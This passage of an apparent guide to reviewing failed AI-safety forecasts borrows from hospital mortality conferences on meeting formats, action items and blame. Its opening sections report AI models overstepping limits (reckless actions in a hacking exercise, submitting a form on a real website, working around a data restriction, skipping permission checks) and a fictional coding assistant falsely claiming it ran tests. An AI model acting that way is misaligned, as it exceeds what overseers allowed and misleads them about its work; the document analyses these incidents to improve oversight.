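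They did find a probable contributing factor, which was the omission of some deliberately impossible training tasks. These tasks reward the model only for accepting that it cannot finish. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

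In the decisions about both Mythos 5 and GPT-4o, decision-makers had a weak warning about behaviour and strong evidence that people liked the product. The Mythos 5 case was also partly a measurement failure, because the tests were too noisy to show whether the difference was real. If a test can't detect a difference large enough to matter, a result of no difference shouldn't reassure anyone.

Anthropic later ran a better experiment. Researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through training, continued training it with a wider set of alignment tasks, and compared the result with the released model. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 with the extra tasks and 4.1 in the released model. Both versions had the same starting point, so the extra tasks are a likely reason for the difference. But the experiment used more of these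 tasks than the version the company had rejected, so it doesn't show how that version would have behaved or whether it would have avoided the incident.

### Sorting the contributing factors

A review that finds many possible causes needs a way to organise them. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose three categories of causes for incidents involving AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data, rewards and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the particular task, including its tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The word "cognitive" here doesn't imply that an AI system has a human mind.

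These categories describe the agent and its surroundings, so a forecast review also needs a category for the organisation that made the forecast. Anthropic's incidents could be sorted like this:

| Category | Contributing factor | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System | Anthropic left some alignment tasks out of Mythos 5's training. | Fairly strong for biased reasoning, weaker for the incident itself |
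| System | Some training tasks rewarded cheating. | Suggestive. A model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 such tasks behaved recklessly in simulations. |
| Contextual | The internet connection was open, and the prompt denied it. | Strong for the connection, less certain for the effect of the prompt |
| Contextual | Some tasks became impossible, and the models had no working way to give up. | Strong for the research model, which always quit within four turns of losing its target when it had a clear way to do so |
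| Cognitive | Mythos 5 treated signs of the real internet as part of a simulation. | Fairly strong |
| Cognitive | Opus 4.7 did not check whether it had permission. | Strong |
| Organisational | Nobody had tested the models on an exercise with mixed signs of reality and no permitted solution. | Strong, by Anthropic's own account |

The fourth factor was another misconfiguration, which prevented the early version of Opus 4.6 from abandoning its task. It tried to do so eight times. Its later actions were still reckless, but a working command for giving up would have been a simple precaution.

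Some factors fit more than one category. A prompt that wrongly tells the model it has no internet access could count as part of the system or of the context, and Ezell and colleagues advise choosing whichever category best helps people find a remedy. They also note that cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of an incident but arise from the other factors. A reviewer who concludes only that the model misunderstood, or that the forecaster was overconfident, has therefore stopped too soon.

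The sorting depends on good records. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs of all of an agent's inputs and outputs, a history of changes to the system and details of its tools. For a serious incident, investigators may also need the exact version of the model so that they can rerun it. The fourth Anthropic incident took place in January and was discovered in August. Ezell and colleagues give 30 days as Anthropic's default storage period for inputs and outputs. If the company had deleted its test records after that period, nobody could have found the incident by checking them in August. Forecast reviewers need the dated forecasts and the evidence behind them to be kept for just as long.

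### Testing the diagnosis on later events

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address the causes of misbehaviour. A lab can begin to check this by turning its diagnosis into a forecast. For example, if it thinks flawed training tasks made a model reckless, it can predict that removing them will make the next model less reckless, including in situations the lab did not train for.

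In its September diagnosis, Anthropic also made a kind of forecast. It thought the misbehaviour was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, when nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases in which Claude had overstepped, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction on data. Anthropic rated these as much less severe than the earlier incidents, with minimal effects, so they don't refute the September forecast, but they do suggest that milder overstepping also happens outside the original hacking exercises.

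The word "unlikely" is too vague for anyone to tell whether a forecast was right. A register entry could instead give a 90% chance that reviewers will find no unauthorised access to an outside system in 100,000 randomly chosen internal coding sessions over the next six months. The reviewers should judge each session by its actions and results before they read the model's reasoning. If they find several cases, the lab will need to reopen the diagnosis as well as fix the individual problems.

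## Running the meeting and following up its decisions

After investigators work out why a forecast failed, the lab has to decide what to change. A meeting can help if it includes people who know something the investigators missed and somebody who can approve the changes. Hospitals have tested several ways of running such meetings. Fixed formats seem to make presentations clearer, but there is much less evidence that they improve decisions.

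### What a fixed format improves

One common format is SBAR, short for situation, background, assessment and recommendation, which hospitals borrowed from high-risk industries. In the surgical version, a trainee has 15 minutes to state what went wrong, give the relevant history, analyse the causes, review published research and propose changes. At least five minutes of discussion follow.

Mitchell, Lee and Arora (2013), in *Improving the quality of the surgical morbidity and mortality conference*, compared presentations before and after trainees adopted this version. According to the *Morbidity & Mortality Conference Manual* (Dargon, Mitchell and Sevdalis, 2012), the overall quality score rose from 61 to 67.5 out of 75, and the audience answered 78% of questions about the cases correctly, up from 60%.

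Both results may overstate the benefit. The researchers built the scoring form around the format, so presenters who followed it were likely to gain points. They also wrote new questions for every case, and the later questions may have been easier. Seven of the form's 15 items cover the patient's background, and only two cover recommendations. A presenter could get the lowest marks for recommendations and full marks for everything else and still score 67, about the same as a typical presentation in the new format.

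The template that Dermody and colleagues tested at the University of Michigan had a similar weakness. It gave presenters eight slides for a ten-minute talk, followed by five minutes of discussion, and the department usually covered three cases in an hour. The researchers compared 127 audience ratings from three monthly meetings before the change with 61 from the three meetings after it, or only about nine cases in each period. The largest improvement, 0.63 standard deviations, was in how clearly presenters explained the choice of case. The smallest, 0.27, was in identifying corrective actions, and the researchers did not list it as statistically significant. Overall quality had little room to improve because the audience had already rated it 4.5 out of 5 before the change.

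Besides the presentation, the Ottawa model covers choosing cases, inviting other professions and passing recommendations to a committee. In the test described earlier, *Implementation of a structured hospital-wide morbidity and mortality rounds model*, clinicians who answered online surveys reported that thinking biases were discussed 37% of the time before the change and 55% afterwards, and that problems in the hospital's systems were discussed 42% of the time before and 62% afterwards. But in-person surveys during the programme gave 85% for biases and 87% for system problems. The two kinds of survey differ by more than the reported improvement, so it is hard to tell how often these discussions took place. The 45 action items are better evidence of change, although that is only about two for each of the 24 groups.

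Samost-Williams, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Perioperative Team-Based Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, reviewed studies of surgical conferences that included several specialties or professions. They screened 779 studies and kept seven, none of which had a control group. The successful conferences tended to investigate cases beforehand, use a standard presentation, appoint a moderator and follow up. Participants thought moderators were important, but no study had formally tested whether moderators helped.

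In one of the seven studies, a structured format raised the share of complications that most participants considered avoidable from 23% to 54%. Samost-Williams and colleagues interpret this as better recognition of avoidable harm, but it could equally be hindsight bias, which a detailed account of the complication may strengthen. A lab that adopts a fixed format should therefore collect its blind reviewers' judgements before anyone sees the presentation.

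Inviting people from other teams has slightly better support. In a survey of 353 paediatric surgeons, 55% considered conferences with other departments effective, compared with 47% for conferences without them. *Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (2016), a review of 32 articles, also found that mixed groups were more likely to agree on an action item.

### A 60-minute agenda for a lab

None of these studies covered reviews of AI forecasts, so the agenda below is an inference from hospital practice. It assumes two cases at each monthly meeting.

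| Minutes | What happens | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | Check action items that are late, finished or due for a test of their effect | Recorder |
| 7–12 | Case 1: what the lab forecast, what happened and what staff knew at the time | Presenter |
| 12–14 | Corrections and missing context | Forecast owner |
| 14–19 | The likeliest explanation, then the best alternative | Presenter, then dissenter |
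| 19–27 | Open discussion | Facilitator |
| 27–32 | Decision, with the exact wording on screen | Facilitator and recorder |
| 32–57 | Case 2, in the same order | As above |
| 57–60 | Read back each decision, owner and deadline | Recorder |

EMOttawa recommends a minimum of 30 minutes, divided equally between description, analysis and discussion. The lab can manage with 25 minutes if everyone has read the case file, because the presenter then doesn't need to retell the whole story. UCSF's *Conference Principles* allows only five minutes for the presentation. A complicated case should get the whole hour.

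#### Who does what

In hospitals the presenter is usually someone who treated the patient. The Ottawa guide requires this because clinical records leave out much of what influenced a decision. *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* notes that people involved in a case may feel shame or guilt, and suggests that they could help prepare the presentation and contribute from the audience instead. This seems better for a lab. An investigator from another team presents, and the forecast owner checks the facts beforehand and has two minutes to correct the account.

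The presenter also needs enough standing to recommend a change to a senior manager's work. When hospitals in Peru adapted SBAR, participants removed the assessment and recommendations from junior doctors' slides. *Standardization of Trauma, General Surgical Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* reports that they thought the juniors lacked experience and that advising their seniors could damage relations in the group. The change may have made sense in those hospitals, but a lab that did the same would lose the most useful part of the presentation.

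If the register lists someone who disagreed with the forecast, that person is the natural choice for dissenter. Otherwise the facilitator asks someone to argue for the strongest rival explanation in the case file. None of the hospital studies above tested this role, so the recorder should note how often the dissenter's argument changes the decision.

The facilitator keeps time, holds questions until the discussion, invites quieter people to speak and asks for a specific change when someone proposes being more careful. The forecast owner and the owner's manager should not facilitate. Neither should anyone who approved the release or whose targets depend on the next release date, because they could steer the discussion away from a delay. The most senior person in the room is also a poor choice, since others may wait for that person's opinion before giving their own.

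Somebody with the authority to approve staff time and money should still attend, as a participant. Without such a person, the group can only make suggestions. The Ottawa guide lists having no way to act on problems as one of the four main reasons its hospital's old conferences were ineffective.

#### What to prepare

Much of the work happens before the meeting. *Quality Improvement Focused Morbidity and Mortality Rounds* (Churchill, Murphy and Smith, 2020) cites a recommendation that hospitals choose cases at least four weeks ahead. A lab could do the same for its planned reviews. By the week before the meeting, the investigators should have collected the blind reviewers' judgements and tested the main explanations, and the facilitator should have rehearsed the presentation with the presenter. Everyone attending should get the case file two days ahead. An urgent review has to fit all this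 into a few days, so its conclusions will be more tentative.

The case file can begin with a one-page summary in the SBAR order. Here is what it might contain for one of the fictional lab's misses, the coding assistant that claimed to have run tests when it hadn't:

- **Situation:** The lab gave a 5% chance that reviewers would find 20 or more false reports in 10,000 coding sessions. They found 64.
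- **Background:** The forecast came from a simulator, in which the model made six false reports per 10,000 sessions. Nobody on the forecasting team had seen records of real sessions.
- **Assessment:** The testing software never crashed in the simulator. In real use it crashed in about 10% of sessions, and 50 of the 64 false reports followed a crash. When investigators made it crash in 2,000 simulated sessions, the model made 100 false reports, or 5%. At that rate, 1,000 crashes in 10,000 real sessions would produce about 50 false reports, which matches the real figure.
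- **Recommendation:** Make the software crash in the simulator as often as it does in real use.

Surgeons add a review of published research. A lab could also search its own earlier reviews to see whether it had already found this cause and supposedly fixed it.

### Weak and strong action items

Hospital safety researchers often rate recommendations as weaker the more they rely on people remembering to behave differently. Weak recommendations include training, reminders and telling staff about an incident. Reviewing a policy is typically rated as medium. Strong recommendations change the conditions people work in, for example by standardising equipment or simplifying a process.

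*Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* analysed 300 hospital investigations containing 1,006 recommendations. Only 6% of the classifications were strong, while 51% were medium and 43% weak. Four-fifths of the investigations contained no strong recommendation. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of many such studies, put the strong share at less than 7%.

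Dermody and colleagues describe a strong change, one that removed a fault rather than reminding doctors to check for it. Straight after surgery, doctors at their hospital ordered treatment to prevent blood clots, but the computer system dropped the order when the patient moved to a ward. Junior doctors had known about this for years and worked around it. After a conference discussed one such case, the hospital changed the software within two weeks so that orders now move with the patient.

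The fictional lab could respond to its coding-assistant miss in either way:

| | Weak action item | Strong action item |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Remind forecasters to think about how real use differs from simulation. | Add crashes to the simulator at the rate found in real sessions. Stop accepting release forecasts from the old version. |
| Owner | The forecasting team | The engineer in charge of the coding simulator |
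| Deadline | As soon as possible | 15 October 2027 |
| Quick test | None | Run the current model in the new simulator. There is an 80% chance that it will make 35 to 85 false reports per 10,000 sessions. |
| Test at the next release | None | There is a 75% chance that the new simulator's forecast will be within a factor of two of the real rate. For the old simulator, the chance is 20%. |

The quick test can show that the engineer made the change properly, but it is weak evidence of better forecasting because the team already knows the answer it is trying to match. The next release is a fairer test, and running both the old and new simulators on it also lets the lab see whether the forecast improved because of the change or would have improved anyway. Labs should use this advantage over hospitals, which can't treat the same patient under both old and new procedures.

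A change's strength describes what kind of change it is and does not guarantee that it will help. The Ottawa guide's ranking comes from theory about how people work with equipment and procedures. A well-engineered fix will be useless if the diagnosis is wrong. If the repaired simulator produces only ten false reports per 10,000 sessions, the lab should reopen the investigation.

This action item also won't stop customers from getting false reports. The lab could address that separately by having the coding tool show the test log, and by blocking any claim that a test passed unless a log supports it. That change needs its own owner and forecast, such as an 85% chance of fewer than five false reports in the next 10,000 sessions.

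### Following up

François and colleagues followed the decisions of 59 French conferences for a year. They found 282 improvement initiatives in 42 of the conferences and none in the other 17. Hospitals fully carried out 66% of the initiatives and partly carried out another 10%. That is a respectable record, given that only 53% had a named person in charge and 34% had a timeline. The hospitals assessed in some way whether 26% of the initiatives worked, but used an indicator or audit for only 12%.

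To compare conferences, the researchers gave each initiative up to six points: one for a person in charge, one for a timeline, and up to two each for completion and evaluation. They then added up the points for each conference. Those in the upper half differed from the rest in several ways:

| Feature | Lower-scoring conferences | Higher-scoring conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Standard presentation with slides | 29% | 81% |
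| Record of decisions | 57% | 94% |
| Agenda sent out beforehand | 36% | 71% |
| Published research presented | 4% | 39% |
| Earlier actions checked at each meeting | 4% | 23% |
| Median length | 80 minutes | 118 minutes |

François and colleagues concluded that only two features, the standard presentation and the record of decisions, passed their stricter test for multiple comparisons, although the p-value they give for presenting research, 0.001, would also pass. Those two features were still associated with high scores after adjustment for other differences, with odds ratios of 2.9 and 3.3.

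The link with records is partly built into the method, because researchers watched only one meeting of each conference and found other initiatives in its documents. A group that wrote nothing down would therefore seem to have decided little. The scoring also favours quantity, since ten initiatives that have a person in charge but never go any further earn ten points, while one that the hospital completes and properly evaluates earns six at most. Well-organised departments may also both keep better records and get more done. Keeping a record takes little enough effort to be worthwhile anyway, but the study can't show that it causes anyone to finish the work.

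#### Tracking fewer changes

*Educational quality improvement report*, by Bechtold, Scott and colleagues, describes a 2007 programme at the University of Missouri that kept a list of its conference's recommendations and their progress. The conference produced 121 recommendations, and the team pursued the 39 that seemed most likely to have a large effect. It completed 23 of these, had partly completed or was still working on 11, and abandoned five as impractical or redundant.

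The Missouri team completed 59% of the recommendations it pursued but only 19% of those it made. Churchill and colleagues mention the ratio of completed to proposed changes as a possible measure of a conference's effectiveness. By that measure the team did badly, although dropping 82 less promising ideas may have been its best decision. A team could also get a perfect ratio by proposing only trivial changes. Churchill and colleagues cite another programme that successfully initiated 82% of its projects, but that figure doesn't show how many it finished.

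A lab should therefore record every suggestion but approve no more than two action items per review. At six reviews a quarter, that is at most 48 action items a year. If each review instead produced 3.4 recommendations, the average in the 300 hospital investigations, the lab would have about 80 a year to track.

The meeting should also be able to approve no changes. The checklist in the Royal Australasian College of Surgeons' *Conducting effective morbidity and mortality meetings for improved patient care* (2017) includes making recommendations for every case. This prevents cases from being dropped without a decision, but it may encourage people to invent a change when a reasonable forecast failed because an unlikely event happened. A written reason for making no change would also ensure that the case ends with a decision.

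Each approved item needs two dates, one for finishing the work and another for testing its effect. Some hospitals spend the first five to ten minutes of every conference on old action items, and the lab agenda allows seven, which is enough if the recorder skips items that are on schedule. When an item is late a second time, the manager who approved it should provide what the work needs, set a realistic date, or cancel the item and record why. Items that need another team's help should go on the regular agenda of the group that approves releases, much as recommendations go to a hospital's quality committee under the Ottawa guide.

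### How conferences become ritual

A meeting can continue for years after it stops leading to changes. *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* uses another surgeon's phrase, "rinse and repeat", for conferences where participants discuss a case, list its lessons and go on to the next. Dargon and colleagues worry that badly run conferences become a "tick-box" exercise. Four patterns described in the hospital literature could also appear in a lab, although no one has studied whether they do.

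People may attend and enjoy a meeting that decides nothing. In the Netherlands, clinicians hold "best practice meetings" to discuss results from national patient registries. *Advancing learning health care systems with best practice meetings* found that only 22 of 55 such meetings identified best practices or improvement actions, and that organisers scheduled follow-up meetings for just four of the 14 registries. Participants rated the meetings 4 out of 5 on average, though organisers recorded satisfaction for only nine. Attendance is no better as a sign of success. At Missouri it rose from 41 to 50 people, but that is weak evidence about the 23 completed changes.

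Interesting cases can displace important ones. *Developing a weekly patient safety and quality meeting* describes British surgical meetings where people sometimes chose to discuss deaths that staff could have done little to prevent. Discussion can also become narrow. One American surgical programme logged its conference for two years, and according to *Gilding the golden hour*, discussion focused on surgical technique in 65% of 395 cases. That focus may suit trainee surgeons, but the programme could not have known the figure without the log. Staff at an AI lab might similarly spend most of a meeting on clever jailbreaks and seldom ask why managers ignored a test result.

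The same causes may come up repeatedly. On a blog for emergency doctors, McKinney and Malette (2021) describe sitting through conferences where "the same lists of biases" kept returning. A recurring cause may mean that an earlier fix failed, or the cause may just be common in successful forecasts too, which the random checks of those forecasts can show.

Finally, reviewers can recommend reminders instead of redesigning the process. *Our first review*, a study of investigations in Hong Kong's public hospitals, describes a patient who received the wrong dose of an antibiotic after unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. The investigators recommended telling staff about the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting. They had not established what was unclear or why, so they could not identify a specific step in the communication to improve.

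The lab can watch for each pattern over two quarters, or about 12 cases. The thresholds below are guesses, and the lab should adjust them as it gains experience.

| Pattern | Warning sign | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance without decisions | More than two cases end with neither an approved change nor a written reason for making none. | Postpone any meeting that nobody with authority to approve the work can attend. |
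| Interesting cases in place of important ones | More than four cases involve no serious risk and a forecast that affected no decision. | Give the choice of cases to someone else, and have presenters begin with the decision at stake. |
| Recurring causes | A cause returns after the lab has marked its fix as finished. | Spend the next meeting on why the fix failed, before taking new cases. |
| Reminders in place of redesign | More than a third of action items only remind, train or inform people. | Approve a reminder only as a stopgap, with a date for replacing it. |

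Someone who doesn't run the meeting should do the counting. If two or more warning signs are still present two quarters after the lab makes these changes, it should suspend the meeting.

#### When to end the meeting

Changing the format can be enough to fix a meeting that isn't working. Surgeons at Leiden University Medical Center once used their mortality conference mainly to verify entries in a complications database, with little time for discussion. They found this too administrative and began to discuss a single case in depth. In 2016 they split the conference into smaller meetings for each surgical speciality, which developed into weekly reviews of every patient discharged in the past week and every operation planned for the next. The organisers apparently accept that these reviews no longer look much like a traditional mortality conference.

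A lab could make this kind of rethinking routine by setting up the meeting for one year only, so that somebody has to argue for keeping it. Practices can outlast advice to reduce them, as data collection in English schools did. Before renewing the meeting, the lab should ask whether at least half of the changes it tested had the forecast effect, and whether the discussions improved on what the presenters had already proposed.

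The second question is easy to answer if the recorder keeps each presenter's draft recommendation and compares it with the final decision. If the discussion made a significant difference in only two of 24 cases, for example, the investigations might still be valuable, but the presenters could send their reports straight to the managers who decide. The meeting would then need another justification, such as teaching new staff.

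Ending the meeting would save only 54 hours a quarter, the time 12 people spend on three meetings if each meeting takes an hour and the reading for it takes half an hour. The six investigations would still take about 210 hours. A lab that ends the meeting should keep the forecast register, the scoring, the random checks and the urgent reviews, since none of these depends on meeting monthly. To save more time, it will have to investigate fewer cases.

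## Blame and what people are willing to say

Reviewers can learn from logs and scores that a forecast was wrong. Usually only the people involved know that somebody had doubts, skipped a check or softened a number before it reached a manager, and they may keep quiet if they expect to suffer for saying so. But a lab that removes every consequence may excuse negligence. The best evidence on this trade-off comes from surgeons, nurses, teachers and volunteer forecasters, so applying it to AI labs is an inference.

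### What surgeons forgive

The sociologist Charles Bosk spent 18 months in the 1970s watching surgeons train at an American hospital. His book *Forgive and Remember* (1979) sorts their mistakes into four kinds. A surgeon writing for the Association for Academic Surgery has used this classification to teach medical students.

| Kind of error | In surgery | A possible lab equivalent |
|---|---|---|
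| Technical | A stitch comes loose. | A forecaster makes an arithmetic mistake. |
| Judgmental | A surgeon operates on a patient who is too weak. | A forecaster relies too heavily on one test. |
| Normative | A trainee hides a complication from the senior surgeon. | A forecaster leaves a bad test result out of the register. |
| Quasi-normative | A trainee ignores one senior surgeon's personal rule. | A forecaster rejects the research director's favourite method. |

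Senior surgeons generally forgave errors of technique and judgment if the trainee reported them promptly and didn't keep making them. They were much harsher about normative errors, which they saw as moral failures, because they couldn't safely leave patients with someone whose reports they didn't trust. This gave trainees a good reason to admit mistakes, and a lab could reasonably copy this approach.

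It is harder to justify blaming people for quasi-normative errors, which are departures from a senior surgeon's personal preferences. The surgeon who taught the students noticed that many trainees had come to think about each operation in terms of those preferences. The students, who hadn't learned them yet, asked about staples, different stitches and leaving the wound open. If a lab treats doubts about the director's favourite test as disloyalty, its forecasters may also stop thinking of alternatives.

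Rank also affected who could safely admit mistakes. Senior surgeons sometimes made a show of admitting theirs at conferences, which Bosk called putting on the hair shirt. This could teach trainees that good surgeons make mistakes, but trainees had less secure reputations and more to lose by admitting their own. In a later commentary for AHRQ PSNet, Bosk linked the surgeons' hierarchy to the military, since the senior surgeons in the study had worked in army field hospitals in Korea. All of this comes from one hospital about 50 years ago, so it is better evidence of how blame can work than of how common these habits are now.

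### Avoiding the word "error"

Jay Orlander and colleagues, in a 2002 article on mortality conferences subtitled "The Delicate Nature of Learning from Error", wanted doctors to discuss mistakes openly in front of colleagues whose respect they need. *Discussion of medical errors in morbidity and mortality conferences* (Pierluissi, Fischer and colleagues, 2003) measured how often this happened, using trained doctors to observe 332 case presentations in internal medicine and surgery at four American teaching hospitals.

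| | Internal medicine | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with an error that harmed a patient | 18% | 42% |
| Such errors that people discussed as errors | 48% | 77% |
| Errors that people attributed to a particular cause | 38% | 79% |
| Average time per case | 34.1 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Share of time spent on audience discussion | 15.2% | 36.6% |

Longer presentations didn't produce much more discussion. Multiplying the averages gives about five minutes of audience discussion per case in internal medicine and four in surgery. Invited speakers took up 43% of the time in internal medicine and none in surgery. According to UCSF's *Study reviews discussion of medical errors at hospital conferences* (2003), a typical doctor would hear seven discussions of errors a year in internal medicine and 44 in surgery. Four of the ten internal medicine cases in which people discussed errors concerned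 mistakes by other specialists, such as radiologists, compared with nine of 80 in surgery. These numbers are small, but it is easier to be frank about another department's mistakes.

Surgical programmes had to present all deaths and complications, and the researchers suspected that this rule explained many of the differences, so we can't conclude that surgeons were braver. A surgeon who presents a case because the rules require it isn't making a confession. A lab can get the same advantage by choosing some of its cases by the size of the forecast error.

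A rule about cases doesn't control what senior people say about them. In both specialties, discussion leaders seldom used explicit language about errors or acknowledged making one. These observations are now more than 25 years old, and Robert Wachter, a patient safety specialist at UCSF, thought the conferences had already improved by 2003.

### What trainees and clinicians report

Liu reports that trainees' mistakes came up in morning report or a conference less than a third of the time. In 1991, Albert Wu and colleagues asked 114 trainee doctors about their most significant recent mistake, and only 54% had discussed it with the supervising doctor. Trainees who accepted responsibility were more likely to report constructive changes in how they worked, while those who thought their hospital was judgmental were more likely to report defensive changes. The survey relied on trainees' own accounts,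 but it suggests that feeling responsible and feeling judged can have different effects.

Surgeons described similar fears in more recent interviews. One surgeon in *Surgeon and Surgical Trainee Experiences After Adverse Patient Events* compared complications to "a dirty little secret". Another would avoid seeking support within the department, partly because they doubted the conversation would stay confidential. Surgeons who had trained at the hospital where they worked found it easier to seek support because they already had colleagues they trusted. New employees at a lab don't have such colleagues, and they may be the ones who notice that an accepted practice is strange.

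A trainee obstetrician in Ghana, quoted in *Once you get one maternal death*, said many people avoided mortality meetings because they saw them as "a platform for witch-hunting". Yet nearly all the participants found the meetings helpful for learning from mistakes. Several midwives said they weren't included in the reviews or told the conclusions, so they couldn't correct the account or learn from it. Contractors who test a lab's models could easily be left out of its forecast reviews in the same way.

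Interviews can't establish how many clinicians feel this way, but they do suggest some remedies. A trainee in *Residents' perspectives on their training in managing errors in health care* remembered an older colleague telling a morning conference, "I have made this error". Other trainees heard about mistakes only by chance in the junior doctors' office. *Psychological Safety Competency Training During the Clinical Internship* describes a more organised way to share them, a short meeting called "Mistake of the Week" where staff volunteer their mistakes and near misses. It depends on trust, a fixed time and format, people who set an example, and no fear of punishment.

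These meetings are meant to encourage psychological safety, the shared belief that people can admit a mistake or disagree without being humiliated or punished. Psychological safety may lead people to take more care over safety, but taking care over safety may also increase psychological safety, since staff who see their hospital fix problems have a reason to speak up. A lab that wants candour should therefore act on the warnings it gets as well as encourage people to give them.

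### Why an honest team can look careless

In the early 1990s, Amy Edmondson, now known for research on psychological safety, studied drug errors in eight nursing units. She expected units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer errors, but they had more recorded errors. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* (2003) illustrates the puzzle with a hypothetical patient choosing between a unit that reports one error in 500 patient days and one that reports ten times as many.

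Edmondson then had a researcher who didn't know the error rates study how the units worked. In some units nurses talked openly about mistakes, while in others they feared punishment, and the more open units tended to have higher recorded error rates. So the better-led units were probably more willing to report errors. The study covered only eight units, so it can't show that these units also made fewer errors, and an unusually high count can still come from poor work.

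The same problem would affect any lab that ranked teams by the misses they reported. Suppose Team A makes 20 mistakes in a quarter and reports 15, while Team B makes 40 and reports eight. Team A then looks almost twice as bad as Team B. An outsider can correct this by searching a random sample of each team's logs for mistakes. If the outsider finds ten from each team, Team A will probably have reported seven or eight of its ten and Team B only two. Dividing each team's total reports by the share of its sampled mistakes that it had reported gives roughly the right totals.

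For the same reason, managers shouldn't worry if staff nominate more failures soon after reviews begin. They should worry more if nominations fall while log searches keep finding the same number of problems.

### The case against blame-free reviews

Russell (2021) writes in *Improving surgery* that his department's conference now puts less emphasis on individual performance, with the surgeon as "crew member" instead of "captain". He considers this appropriate for finding flaws in the hospital's systems. But if reviewers never examine individual conduct, they can't tell whether a careful person made an easy mistake or a careless one ignored a clear warning.

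Repetition matters too. Anyone can forget a check once, but someone who has forgotten it six times, after colleagues made it easy to remember, may be unable or unwilling to do the job. People who do it properly will resent a review that treats them the same way. Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in 2009 that hospitals should penalise doctors who repeatedly ignore well-proven rules, such as washing their hands, once the hospital has made those rules practical to follow. Wu's trainees were also less likely to report constructive changes when they attributed their mistakes to overwork. They may well have been right, but that explanation can leave a person with nothing to learn from the mistake.

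Blame-free language may protect senior people most. An engineer's mistake is a visible act, such as entering the wrong setting. But if an executive sets a launch date that leaves no time for testing, reviewers will be tempted to call the problem "schedule pressure", which leaves out that somebody set the schedule. A review should establish who had the authority to change it, what that person knew and what alternatives there were, whether or not the decision deserves blame.

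### Just culture and its difficulties

Many hospitals and airlines try to solve this with a "just culture", in which the response depends on what a person did and knew instead of how much harm followed. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, popularised the approach in health care. It separates three kinds of conduct:

| Conduct | Example in a lab | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A forecaster copies a score from the wrong row. | Support the forecaster and make the mistake harder to repeat. |
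| Risky choice | An analyst skips the second reader to meet a deadline, believing that this is harmless. | Coach the analyst and remove the reasons for skipping the check. |
| Recklessness | A manager knows that the filter for biological weapons is broken and launches anyway, without telling anyone. | Begin a disciplinary process. |

The categories are clearly defined but hard to apply. A risky choice is reckless if the person consciously ignored a serious and unjustified danger, so reviewers have to judge what the person was thinking. Hindsight bias affects this judgement too, so reviewers should make it without knowing whether harm followed.

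Another common safeguard is the substitution test, in which reviewers consider whether a similarly qualified colleague would have done the same thing with the same information. The test protects people from unrealistic standards, but it works badly when the whole team has a bad habit, such as skipping a check, because almost any colleague would have done the same. In that case, reviewers should look beyond the one analyst and find out who allowed the habit to develop.

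Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, has argued that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters as much as where it is. If managers classify their subordinates' conduct and nobody classifies the managers' own, staff will have little reason to trust the result. The system also can't remove fear entirely, because someone deciding whether to report a mistake has to guess how a stranger will classify it, and may reasonably stay silent.

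### Being accountable for a forecast

A lab can hold forecasters accountable for how they reached a judgment (process accountability) or for whether it proved right (outcome accountability). In research on this distinction, accountability usually means expecting to justify a judgment to someone else, which is much milder than expecting punishment.

*Improving Teachers' Judgments* (Pit-ten Cate, Krolak-Schwerdt and colleagues, 2014) cites experiments in which accountability reduced bias, increased it or made no difference. It cites the same 1996 work by Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates as evidence both of less overconfidence and of more bias. These findings are easier to reconcile because the 1996 experiments compared process accountability, which improved some aspects of people's judgment, with outcome accountability, which tended to make it more erratic.

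A much longer experiment by Welton Chang and colleagues, published in 2017, was more favorable to outcome accountability. They randomly assigned more than a thousand participants in a ten-month forecasting tournament to process accountability, outcome accountability, both or neither. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than those with neither. Those accountable for outcomes beat those accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters accountable for process shared their knowledge more effectively, which made people who read their work more accurate. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for process, and shared knowledge better than those accountable only for outcomes.

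One plausible reason for the difference is that tournament forecasters had months of scored questions to learn from, while people in a short experiment may have become nervous without having time to learn. A lab should probably both score forecasts and require reasons that colleagues can use. The tournament doesn't show what happens when people can lose their jobs over a bad score.

#### What accountability did to teachers

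Pit-ten Cate and colleagues describe experiments on teachers who recommended pupils for different types of secondary school. Teachers with low accountability were twice as likely to recommend the highest track for pupils without an immigrant background as for ethnic minority pupils, even after the researchers controlled for achievement. Teachers with high accountability made no such distinction. In another of the group's studies, just asking teachers how accountable they felt made their decisions more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that there is little evidence on accuracy, as opposed to bias, and that it is not known whether the benefits last.

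They also describe four ways in which people cope with having to justify themselves, all of which could appear in a lab:

- People who know what their audience thinks tend to agree with it. A lab should therefore collect forecasts before the launch manager gives an opinion.
- People who don't know the audience's views tend to criticise their own reasoning in advance. This is the response a lab wants, though it can also make people more sensitive to risk.
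- People who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending their position. Telling forecasters about the review before they forecast should work better than surprising them afterwards.
- People who answer to audiences in conflict may delay or avoid judging at all. A forecaster caught between the safety and product teams needs a deadline and one person to report to.

### How punishment distorts forecasts

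The Brier score treats errors in both directions alike, but managers seldom do. Suppose a forecaster's blame grows with the square of the error, as the Brier score does, but a manager punishes unexpected harm ten times as severely as a false alarm. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability p will then minimise the expected blame by reporting:

10p ÷ (1 + 9p)

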